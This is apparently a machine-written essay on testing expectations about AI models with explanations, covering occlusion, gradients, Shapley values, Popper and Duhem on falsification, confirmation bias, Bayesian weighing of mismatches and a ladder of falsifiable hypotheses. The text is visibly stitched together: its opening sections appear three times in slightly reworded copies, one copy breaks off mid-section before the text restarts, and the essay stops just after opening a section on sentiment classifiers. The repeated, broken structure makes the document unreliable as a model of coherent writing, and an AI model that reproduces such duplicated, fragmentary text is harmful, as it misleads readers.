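# Falsification in explainable AI: testing expected model behaviour against explanations

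## Explanations, expectations and what a mismatch can show

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing how a model arrives at its outputs. These methods are needed because nobody writes the rules of a neural network by hand. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, and those numbers mean little to a human reader. An explanation is a smaller, more readable account of what the model computes. Engineers use explanations to find bugs, and banks use them to justify refusals to customers.

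Explanations can also serve as tests. People who build or audit a model usually have a view of how it works, or should work, before they look inside. Such a view, stated in advance, is an expectation. It becomes a hypothesis once it is precise enough that an observable result would count against it. A mismatch occurs when the explanation differs from what the hypothesis predicted.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of open problems in the field (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), describes the standard example, a classifier that labelled pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them happened to carry. Researchers call the watermark a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A heatmap exposes this kind of shortcut by colouring the pixels that mattered most to the classifier's answer.

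The model is at fault in this case, as most people assume when they hear about it. But a heatmap can also highlight a watermark because the heatmap method is misleading or the auditor's script has a bug. In other cases, the model is sound and the person's idea of the task is wrong. Most of the difficulty is in working out which of these has happened.

### What a feature attribution measures

A trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, made up of features *x*₁ to *x*_d, and returns a number *f*(*x*). For a loan model, the features might be income and debt, and the output an estimated chance of repayment. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values and the output is a score for one class, such as "horse". A global explanation describes the function as a whole, while a local explanation covers the output for a single input, such as one applicant or one photograph.

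The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Several methods produce these numbers, and they measure slightly different things.

Occlusion measures how far a model's output drops when part of the input is covered. If the "horse" score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a grey square hides a watermark, the watermark gets an attribution of 0.6.

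Gradient methods use the slope of the function, which is how fast *f*(*x*) changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. A computer can find the slopes for every pixel in one pass, so these methods need little computation. But a slope only describes the function very close to the input. If the score has already levelled off near its maximum, a decisive pixel can have a slope close to zero.

The third approach comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and the same arithmetic can divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. SHAP is a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values.

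In an invented example, a loan model with two features outputs 0.5 with neither feature present, 0.9 with income only, 0.3 with debt only and 0.7 with both. The features can be added in two orders. If income comes first, it raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and debt then lowers it to 0.7, a loss of 0.2. If debt comes first, it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.2, and income then raises it to 0.7, a gain of 0.4. Each feature has the same effect in both orders, so income gets +0.4 and debt gets −0.2. These sum to +0.2, the change from 0.5 to 0.7.

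Both orders gave the same answer because the two features did not interact. Had the output with both been 0.8, income would have added 0.4 in one order and 0.5 in the other, for an average of 0.45, and debt would have averaged −0.15. The sum would again have equalled the total change, now 0.3. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in the set *S* are present, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

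φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves *i* out. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features already make more than a million sets, so software usually works with a sample or some other approximation.

When a feature is not "present", the method still has to choose a value for it, because a loan model cannot run with income left blank. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), sets out the main options. The method can insert a fixed reference value, incomes drawn from other applicants whatever their debt, or only incomes that go with this applicant's level of debt. The last two options agree in general only if income and debt are independent, which is rare in real data.

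The choice of attribution method can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose a photograph carries the same watermark in two corners, and the model returns 0.9 if at least one of them is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Occluding one corner at a time gives each watermark an attribution of zero, because the score stays at 0.9 while the other is visible. The Shapley value averages each watermark's contribution over both orders in which they can be added. The first one added raises the score by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. An auditor who used only occlusion would clear a model whose score depends entirely on the watermarks.

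Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means both rank the features in the same order). Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. The disagreement still means that faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, needs separate evidence for each method and each use.

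### How a model should decide and how it does

The expectation that "the classifier relies on the animal" can be a norm, that a horse classifier *should* rely on the animal, or a belief, that this particular classifier *does*. The same person often holds both, which makes them easy to confuse. But a suspicious auditor might hold the norm and believe that the model breaks it. A heatmap centred on the watermark would then agree with the auditor's belief and conflict with the norm.

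If an auditor's belief about a model turns out to be wrong, the auditor has to revise the belief, but the model may be perfectly good. If the model violates a norm, someone has to choose between repairing the model and reconsidering the norm. A heatmap can be evidence that the model violates the norm, but it can't settle that choice, because whether the norm is sensible depends on facts about the task.

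People also confuse expectations about a model with expectations about the world. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from a proxy that does not cause the outcome. Suppose a loan officer knows that income drives repayment and therefore expects income to top the list of attributions. The officer is using knowledge of borrowers to make a prediction about the model. If another variable ranks first, the officer may still be right about borrowers.

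### Popper's schema and Duhem's objection

The logic of testing by refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted a criterion to separate scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims, and he settled on falsifiability, which requires a scientific theory to rule something out.

> If H, then E.
> Not E.
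> So not H.

Let H be the hypothesis that the classifier recognises horses by the animal, and E the prediction that most of the weight in its heatmaps will be on the animal. If H is true, E is true. But most of the weight is on the watermark, so E is false, and therefore H is false. This form of argument, called *modus tollens*, is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

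The problem is the first premise. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, decades before Popper was read in English. His example was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Combined with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured it and found that light travels more slowly in water. Many concluded that the projectile theory was false. Duhem replied that the experiment showed only that the theory and its added assumptions could not all be true. He thought that, with enough effort, physicists could have kept the projectiles and changed other assumptions to match Foucault's result.

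So the first line of the schema should read "if H *and* A₁ *and* A₂ … *and* Aₙ, then E". The A's are auxiliary assumptions, which the test takes for granted along with the hypothesis H. When E fails, it follows only that H or at least one of the A's is false.

The extra letters in "(ab)use" also matter outside physics. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, about the trial of the Dutch nurse Lucia de B., applies the same term to a calculation put before the court.

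## Explanations, expectations and what a mismatch can show

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops methods for showing how a model arrives at its outputs. These methods are needed because a neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, and the numbers mean little to a person who reads them. An explanation is a shorter, more readable account of what the model computes. Engineers use explanations to find bugs, and banks use them to justify a refusal to a customer.

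Explanations can also serve as tests. People who build or audit a model usually have a view of how it works, or should work, before they look inside. That view is an expectation if they state it in advance. It becomes a hypothesis when it is precise enough that an observable result would count against it. A mismatch occurs when the explanation differs from what the hypothesis predicted.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, describes the standard example, a classifier that identifies pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them carry. The watermark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A heatmap, which colours the pixels that mattered most to the classifier's output, can expose the shortcut.

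In the watermark example, the model is at fault, as most people who hear it assume. But a heatmap that highlights a watermark could also result from a misleading heatmap method or a bug in the auditor's script. In other cases, the model is sound and the person has misunderstood the task. Most of the difficulty is in working out which of these has happened.

### What a feature attribution measures

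A trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* with *d* features and returns a number *f*(*x*). For a loan model, the features might be income and debt, and the output an estimated chance of repayment. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values and the output is a score for one class, such as "horse". A global explanation describes the whole function, while a local explanation covers the output for one input, such as a particular applicant or photograph.

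A common kind of local explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Several methods produce these numbers, and each measures something slightly different.

Occlusion measures how far a model's output drops when part of the input is covered. If the "horse" score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a grey square hides the watermark, the watermark gets an attribution of 0.6.

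Gradient methods use the slope of *f*(*x*), which is how fast it changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. A computer can find the slopes for every pixel in one pass, so these methods take little computation. But a slope only describes how the function behaves very close to the input, so a decisive pixel can have a slope close to zero if the score has already levelled off near its maximum.

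A third approach uses game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and the same method can divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which features can be added. SHAP is a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values.

A hypothetical loan model with two features, income and debt, outputs 0.5 with neither feature present, 0.9 with income only, 0.3 with debt only and 0.7 with both. If income is added first, it raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and adding debt then lowers it to 0.7, a loss of 0.2. Each feature has the same effect if debt is added first, since the output falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and then rises to 0.7 when income is added. Income therefore gets +0.4 and debt gets −0.2, which add up to +0.2, the change from 0.5 to 0.7.

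Both orders gave the same answer because the two features did not interact. Had the output with both been 0.8, income would have added 0.4 in one order and 0.5 in the other, for an average of 0.45, and debt would have averaged −0.15. The sum would again have equalled the total change, now 0.3. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in the set *S* are present, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

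φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves *i* out. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features already make more than a million sets, so software often settles for an approximation.

A loan model cannot run with income left blank, so when income is not "present", the method has to choose a value to put there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), describes the main options, which are a fixed reference value, incomes drawn from other applicants whatever their debt, and incomes drawn only from applicants with the same level of debt as this one. The last two agree in general only if income and debt are independent, which they rarely are in real data.

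The choice of attribution method can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose a photograph has the same watermark in two corners, and the model returns 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Occluding one corner at a time gives each watermark an attribution of zero, because the other keeps the score at 0.9. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the watermarks can be added. The first adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. An auditor who used only occlusion would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on the watermarks, when its score depends entirely on them.

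Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution depends on assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features. Some of that disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, but it still means that faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, needs its own evidence.

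### How a model should decide and how it does

"The classifier relies on the animal" can express a norm, that a horse classifier *should* rely on the animal, or a belief that this particular classifier *does*. The same person often holds both, which makes them easy to confuse. But a suspicious auditor might hold the norm and believe that the model violates it. A heatmap centred on the watermark would then match the auditor's belief and conflict with the norm.

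If an auditor's belief about a model turns out to be wrong, the auditor has to revise it, but the model itself may be sound. If the model violates a norm, someone has to choose between repairing the model and reconsidering the norm. A heatmap can provide evidence of the violation, but it cannot settle that choice, because whether the norm is sensible depends on facts about the task.

People also confuse expectations about a model with expectations about the world. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, separate the question of why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from a proxy that does not cause the outcome. A loan officer who expects income to top the list of attributions because they know income drives repayment is predicting the model's behaviour from knowledge of borrowers. If another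 variable ranks first, the officer may still be right about borrowers.

### Popper's schema and Duhem's objection

The logic of testing by refutation is usually credited to the philosopher Karl Popper.

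## Explanations, expectations and what a mismatch can show

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine-learning research that develops methods for showing how a model arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in a neural network until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, and the numbers mean little to a person who reads them, so people need explanations, which are shorter, more readable accounts of what the model computes. Engineers use explanations to find bugs, and banks use them to justify refusing a customer.

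Explanations can also serve as tests. People who build or audit a model usually have a view of how it works, or ought to work, before they look inside. Such a view is an expectation if they state it in advance, and it becomes a hypothesis once it is precise enough that an observable result would count against it. A mismatch occurs when the explanation differs from what the hypothesis predicted.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, describes the standard example, a classifier that identifies pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them happen to carry. The watermark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. A heatmap, which colours the pixels that mattered most, can expose the shortcut.

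The model is at fault here, as most people who hear the story assume. But a heatmap that highlights a watermark could also come from a misleading heatmap method or a bug in the auditor's script. In other cases, the model is sound and the person's idea of the task is wrong. Most of the difficulty is in working out which of these has happened.

### What a feature attribution measures

A trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* with *d* features and returns a number *f*(*x*). For a loan model, the features might be income and debt, and the output might be an estimated chance of repayment. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values and the output is a score for one class, such as "horse". A global explanation describes the whole function, while a local explanation covers the output for a single input, such as one loan applicant or one photograph.

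Feature attribution is a common kind of local explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Several methods can produce these numbers, and they measure slightly different things.

Occlusion involves covering part of the input, running the model again and recording how far the output drops. If the "horse" score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a grey square hides a watermark in the image, the watermark gets an attribution of 0.6.

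Gradient methods use the slope of the function, which is how fast *f*(*x*) changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. These methods need little computation because a computer can find the slopes for every pixel in one pass. But a slope only describes how the function behaves very close to the input. If the score has already levelled off near its maximum, a decisive pixel can have a slope close to zero.

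The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. The same arithmetic can divide a model's output among its features. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added. SHAP is a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values.

An invented loan model with two features outputs 0.5 with neither feature present, 0.9 with income only, 0.3 with debt only and 0.7 with both. Adding income first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and adding debt then lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7, a loss of 0.2. Adding debt first lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.2, and adding income then raises it from 0.3 to 0.7, a gain of 0.4. Each feature has the same effect in both orders, so income gets +0.4 and debt gets −0.2. These sum to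 +0.2, the change from 0.5 to 0.7.

Both orders gave the same answer because the two features did not interact. Had the output with both been 0.8, income would have added 0.4 in one order and 0.5 in the other, for an average of 0.45, and debt would have averaged −0.15. The sum would again have equalled the total change, now 0.3. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in the set *S* are present, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

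φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves *i* out. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features already make more than a million sets, so software often settles for an approximation.

When a feature is not "present", the method must choose what to put in its place, since a loan model, for example, cannot run with income left blank. Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out the main options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey. The method can use a fixed reference value, incomes drawn from other applicants regardless of their debt, or only incomes that go with this applicant's level of debt. The last two options agree in general only if income and debt are independent, which they rarely are in real data.

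The choice of attribution method can decide the outcome of a test. Suppose a photograph carries the same watermark in two corners, and the model returns 0.9 if at least one of them is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Occluding one corner at a time gives each watermark an attribution of zero, because the other watermark keeps the score at 0.9. The Shapley value gives each watermark 0.4, because it averages over the two orders in which they can be added, and the first one added raises the score by 0.8 while the second adds nothing. An auditor who occluded only one corner at a time would therefore pass a model that depends entirely on watermarks.

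Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the features identically). Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. But the disagreement still means that faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, needs its own evidence.

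### How a model should decide and how it does

"The classifier relies on the animal" can express two expectations. One is a norm that a horse classifier *should* rely on the animal, and the other is a belief that this particular classifier *does*. The same person often holds both, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can hold one without the other. A suspicious auditor might hold the norm and believe that the model violates it. A heatmap centred on the watermark would then agree with the auditor's belief and conflict with the norm.

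If an auditor's belief about how a model works turns out to be false, the auditor has to revise the belief, but the model itself may be perfectly good. If the model violates a norm for how it should work, someone has to choose between repairing the model and reconsidering the norm. A heatmap can be evidence that the model violates the norm, but it can't settle that choice, because whether the norm is sensible depends on facts about the task.

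People also confuse expectations about a model with expectations about the world. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from an accurate proxy that does not cause the outcome. A loan officer who expects income to top the list of attributions because they know it drives repayment is using knowledge of borrowers to make a prediction about the model. If another variable ranks first, the officer may still be right about borrowers.

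### Popper's schema and Duhem's objection

The usual starting point for testing by refutation is the philosopher Karl Popper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he wanted a criterion to separate scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims. His criterion was falsifiability, which requires a scientific theory to rule something out.

> If H, then E.
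>
> Not E.
>
> So not H.

Let H be the hypothesis that the classifier recognises horses by the animal, and E the prediction that its heatmaps will put most of their weight on the animal. If H is true, then E is true. The heatmaps put most of their weight on the watermark, so E is false, and therefore H is false. This form of argument, *modus tollens*, is valid, meaning that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

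The problem lies in the first premise, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* a generation before Popper. One of his examples was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that this result refuted only the whole group of assumptions together, though many took it to refute the projectile theory itself. He thought that, with enough effort, physicists could have kept the projectiles and changed something else in the group to match Foucault's result.

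So the first line should read: if H *and* A₁ *and* A₂ … *and* Aₙ, then E. The A's are auxiliary assumptions, which the test takes for granted along with its hypothesis, H. When E fails, it follows only that H or at least one of the A's is false.

Ignoring the auxiliary assumptions (the A's in the formula) can do real damage. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* applies the formula to the Dutch prosecution of Lucia de B., who was later acquitted. A statistician had calculated how likely it was that so many incidents would fall in her shifts by chance. The paper argues that an improbable result casts doubt on chance as the explanation only if the auxiliary assumptions behind the calculation are realistic. Otherwise, the result may point to a bad assumption.

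For the horse classifier, the A's include the faithfulness of the heatmap method. They also include the more routine assumptions that the script explained the score for "horse" and not for another class, that the colours line up with the right pixels, and that the chosen photographs are typical.

Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the ailment from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one. People who test AI models are much closer to the watchmaker, because they can edit an input and run the model again, retrain it on cleaned data, or try the explanation method on a different model whose workings they already know.

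Even physicists test assumptions separately more than Duhem acknowledged. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes how particle physicists tested each auxiliary assumption separately and under several conditions, in some cases before they had built the collider. These tests don't provide certainty, because every prediction has some uncertainty, but they reduce the number of assumptions that could explain a failed prediction.

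### Four places to look for the fault

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, trace failed explanations to the model, the explanation method or the user. A mismatch can also come from the test itself. In a well-known case from physics, neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light because an optical cable was poorly attached (*The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, 2015). Each of these four possible sources has its own check.

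- The model or its data: paint the watermark out of horse pictures and onto pictures of cows, and see whether the "horse" score follows the watermark.
- The expectation: find out, from evidence that does not come from the model, whether the unexpected feature has a real connection with the answer.
- The explanation method: run it on a model with a planted fault, a defect that someone put there on purpose, so that the right answer is known.
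- The test set-up: repeat the test on a case with a certain outcome, and have a second person rebuild it from the written description.

The check on the model is an intervention, a deliberate change to see whether the output changes as predicted. It does not rely on the heatmap, so it can confirm or overturn conclusions drawn from the heatmap.

When an explanation conflicts with expectations, there is a case for checking for simple technical faults first, because they are easy to find and may affect the other checks until they are ruled out. Bove and colleagues argue that faithfulness should be assessed before any other quality of an explanation, and that developers can do this without involving users. In practice, many people start by comparing the explanation with their own knowledge. Experts sometimes distrust an accurate prediction or dismiss its explanation as absurd when the explanation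 contradicts what they know. Yet the same paper points out that a counterintuitive explanation is not necessarily a failure, since it can expose a fault in the system or lead to new knowledge.

After a mismatch has been traced to a wrong explanation, the model's behaviour still needs to be explained. *The Logic of Experimental Tests* points out that the negation of an explanation is not itself an explanation. Finding that the classifier does not rely on the animal leaves open what it relies on. The watermark is one candidate, but it still has to be tested.

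### Why a match proves less than it seems to

Even if the heatmaps do fall on the animal, inferring H from "if H, then E" and E is a fallacy, because E might be true for some other reason. For example, a heatmap method that highlights sharp outlines will colour a horse whatever the classifier computes. *Confirmation and Refutation of Theories*, a teaching text on Popper, presents this form of argument alongside *modus tollens* and calls it affirming the consequent.

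The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a broader version of this worry, in which any evidence that supports one theory may support others equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a problem throughout the study of AI models and says that more data alone will not solve it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine *el doctor*. Researchers find a neuron that drives the masculine form. In a toy training set where every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which looks like bias. If it stands for "male", the model only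 marks a gender it already represents. Every training example fits both readings, so telling them apart requires a sentence about a man who is not a doctor or a doctor who is a woman.

Heatmaps show which part of an image matters to a model, but not what about that part matters. Longo and colleagues mention a map that highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a model has classed as a "young adult". The cue could be the whiteness of the teeth or the smile, and someone who expected either would take the map as confirmation.

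Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The classic demonstration is an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants learn that 2-4-6 fits a rule and try to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The experimenter tells them whether each one fits. A typical participant guesses "even numbers increasing by two" and then proposes triples such as 6-8-10, 10-12-14 and 40-42-44, the examples given in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*. These all fit, so the participant announces the guess as the rule, but the actual rule is "three ascending numbers".

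*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that only about 20% of people solve the task at the first attempt. Trying cases that one expects to fit is a reasonable habit, and in many situations it will turn up a counterexample. It cannot do so when the guess is narrower than the true rule, as it is by design in Wason's task. Trying 2-4-7 would have been enough to disprove the guess. When Branchini and colleagues trained people to list the properties of 2-4-6 and then build triples from their opposites, the success rate nearly doubled.

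An auditor who tests a horse classifier only on pictures of horses is like a participant in Wason's 2-4-6 task who proposes 6-8-10, because both check only cases that fit their hypothesis. The classifier's true rule might be "large brown animal on grass", which brown horses in a field would also fit. To tell the two rules apart, the auditor needs pictures on which they disagree, such as a brown cow in the same field or a horse on a beach.

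Bias can also enter after the test. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed advice from an AI system because the explanation does not conflict with the doctor's own view, even though the model does. Wanting to find fault also biases people. Duhem quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard's warning that researchers who want to destroy a theory observe just as poorly as those who want to confirm one, because both keep only the results that suit them.

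### How far a mismatch should move belief

If neither a match nor a mismatch is conclusive, how much each should change one's mind depends on how often the explanation method is wrong, and in which direction. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose 10% of horse classifiers rely on a watermark. When a classifier relies on it, the heatmap highlights the watermark 80% of the time (the detection rate). When a classifier doesn't, the heatmap still highlights it 20% of the time (the false-alarm rate), perhaps because the watermark has crisp edges. An auditor expects the heatmap not to highlight the watermark, but it does. How likely is it that the classifier relies on the watermark?

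Suppose 100 of 1,000 classifiers rely on a watermark, and that the mismatch, a highlighted watermark, appears in 80 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. Of the 260 classifiers that show the mismatch, 80 rely on the watermark, which is 31%. Finding the mismatch therefore about triples the probability that a classifier relies on the watermark, from 10% to 31%, but it is still more likely than not that the classifier doesn't.

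Now cut the false-alarm rate to 2%. Only 18 of the 900 sound classifiers produce the mismatch, and 80 out of 98 is 82%. In symbols, with *r* for the false-alarm rate:

P(uses watermark | mismatch) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + *r* × 0.9).

Better detection would have helped much less than fewer false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100%, with the false alarm rate still at 20%, would increase the probability that a mismatch indicates a fault only from 31% to 36%. When faults are rare, an auditor who wants mismatches to be good evidence of faults should reduce false alarms first.

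The same table of 1,000 classifiers also shows how much a match lowers the belief that a classifier uses the watermark. With 80% detection and 20% false alarms, 740 classifiers produce a clean heatmap and 20 of those use the watermark, so belief drops from 10% to just under 3%. If detection fell to 30%, a clean heatmap would lower belief only to about 9%, so a match provides very little reassurance when the method rarely detects the watermark.

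A second heatmap highlighting the watermark would raise the probability from 31% to 64% if the heatmaps' errors were independent, but they probably are not. A method that reacts to crisp edges will do so on the next photograph too, so the second heatmap repeats the first one's mistake. An intervention, such as erasing the watermark, adds more evidence because it is unlikely to go wrong in the same way. An auditor who has never tried the method on models with known workings can also only guess the false-alarm rate that the formula needs.

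### From intuition to a strong hypothesis

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the study of neural networks relied too heavily on intuition and that this had produced illusory progress. They accepted intuition as a source of ideas, but objected that people stopped there without checking that a method reflected the model or that a striking example was typical.

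Pictures make this worse, in their view, because a vivid image makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. Few researchers measured anything or ran controlled experiments to see whether explanations helped their intended users. Above all, researchers rarely stated a falsifiable hypothesis.

The paper supports this criticism with two case studies, one on heatmaps and one on single neurons. Some heatmap methods produced almost the same picture after researchers had scrambled the model's parameters. The pictures looked right because they tended to follow edges, which people notice anyway. The methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear", as Leavitt and Morcos put it. In the second case, a well-known study had found a neuron in a language network that responded to sentiment, which suggested that the network used it to tell praise from complaint. When later researchers switched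 the neuron off, the network detected sentiment about as well as before, which was evidence against that explanation even though the neuron did respond to sentiment.

Their remedy is a ladder of four hypotheses about feature-selective neurons, those that respond to one kind of thing, such as curves.

The hypothesis that such neurons are the foundation of how networks function is very weak. Nobody can test it, because nobody knows what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.

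The weak hypothesis is that if feature selectivity matters, one should find feature-selective neurons. This is an improvement because it could turn out to be false. But it sets no baseline for how many such neurons would appear by chance, and they might exist without doing anything useful.

The average hypothesis is a causal claim that the network needs feature selectivity to reach its best accuracy. If this is true, ablating the selective neurons (switching them off) should lower the network's accuracy on test data, so an experiment that found no drop would refute the claim.

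The strong hypothesis also predicts the size of the effect and names a competing explanation, so either result would count against one of the two. Ablating curve neurons should reduce accuracy on pictures that contain curves, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies instead on patterns spread across many neurons, removing such a pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

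The ladder carries over to heatmaps without much trouble. For the horse classifier, the rungs might read like this.

| Rung | Hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The classifier understands horses. | Nothing that anyone has specified |
| Weak | If the classifier uses the animal, heatmaps should put some weight on it. | Heatmaps with no weight on the animal, which are unlikely in any case |
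| Average | If the classifier needs the animal, covering it should lower the "horse" score. | A score that stays put |
| Strong | Covering the animal should lower the score more than covering an equal area elsewhere, watermark included; if the classifier relies on the watermark, covering that should lower it more. | A larger drop for the watermark, or no difference |

A stronger hypothesis is easier to refute, but it still depends on auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in one of those assumptions instead (Duhem's problem). For example, a grey patch over a horse makes a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. This is why it matters to compare the result with that of covering an equal area elsewhere in the picture. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge a similar limit in their own example: ablating a neuron in a finished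 network cannot show whether the network had to develop selective neurons.

### Where the field stands

Three years later, the manifesto by Longo and colleagues took up the call, listing the need to devise criteria for the falsifiability of explanations among 27 open problems. Its reasoning is partly legal. People ask for explanations to settle who is accountable, so a wrong explanation can lead them to blame someone who did nothing wrong. Yet the field had no agreed account of when an explanation is incorrect. The manifesto recommends Popper, hypothesis testing and experiment as guides, but it does not supply the criteria.

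*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a hypothesis about what some part of a model does, together with evidence that verifies it. The hypothesis can be in plain language even if the evidence is technical, much as a patient can understand what a beta-blocker does without reading the trials. Under this definition, a part of a model is explainable only if someone can supply both the hypothesis and the evidence.

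*Position*, a paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the lack of falsifiable claims among the structural problems of explainability research. The researchers used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve, though 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The paper's checklist for authors includes the question of whether any experiment could refute the main claim.

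Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed a small sample of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight of them (23.5%) either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it based on their expectations. Fifteen (44.1%) had compared explanations with expert knowledge. If people accept an explanation because it agrees with what experts expect, they can no longer use it to find out whether the experts are right, because they will see every mismatch as a bad explanation. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) makes a related complaint about medical imaging, where researchers rarely test or criticise explanations.

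Research on the internal parts of models has come closer to the standard because it relies more on interventions. Lee and colleagues credit it for this but find that many current claims still fall short. Changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour. They cite a feature that researchers had linked to a chatbot's refusals using text formatted as conversations, a finding that did not hold when the same model processed ordinary web text.

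## Sentiment and paraphrase classifiers: rules that predict attributions

A sentiment classifier estimates whether a text, such as a sentence from a film review, expresses a positive or negative opinion. A feature attribution gives each word a score, which is above zero if the word pushed the output towards "positive" and below zero if it pushed the output the other way. Someone who sees high scores on "charming" in one review and "flawless" in another will probably conclude that positive words raise the output, although two scores are weak evidence for a claim about every positive word in every review.

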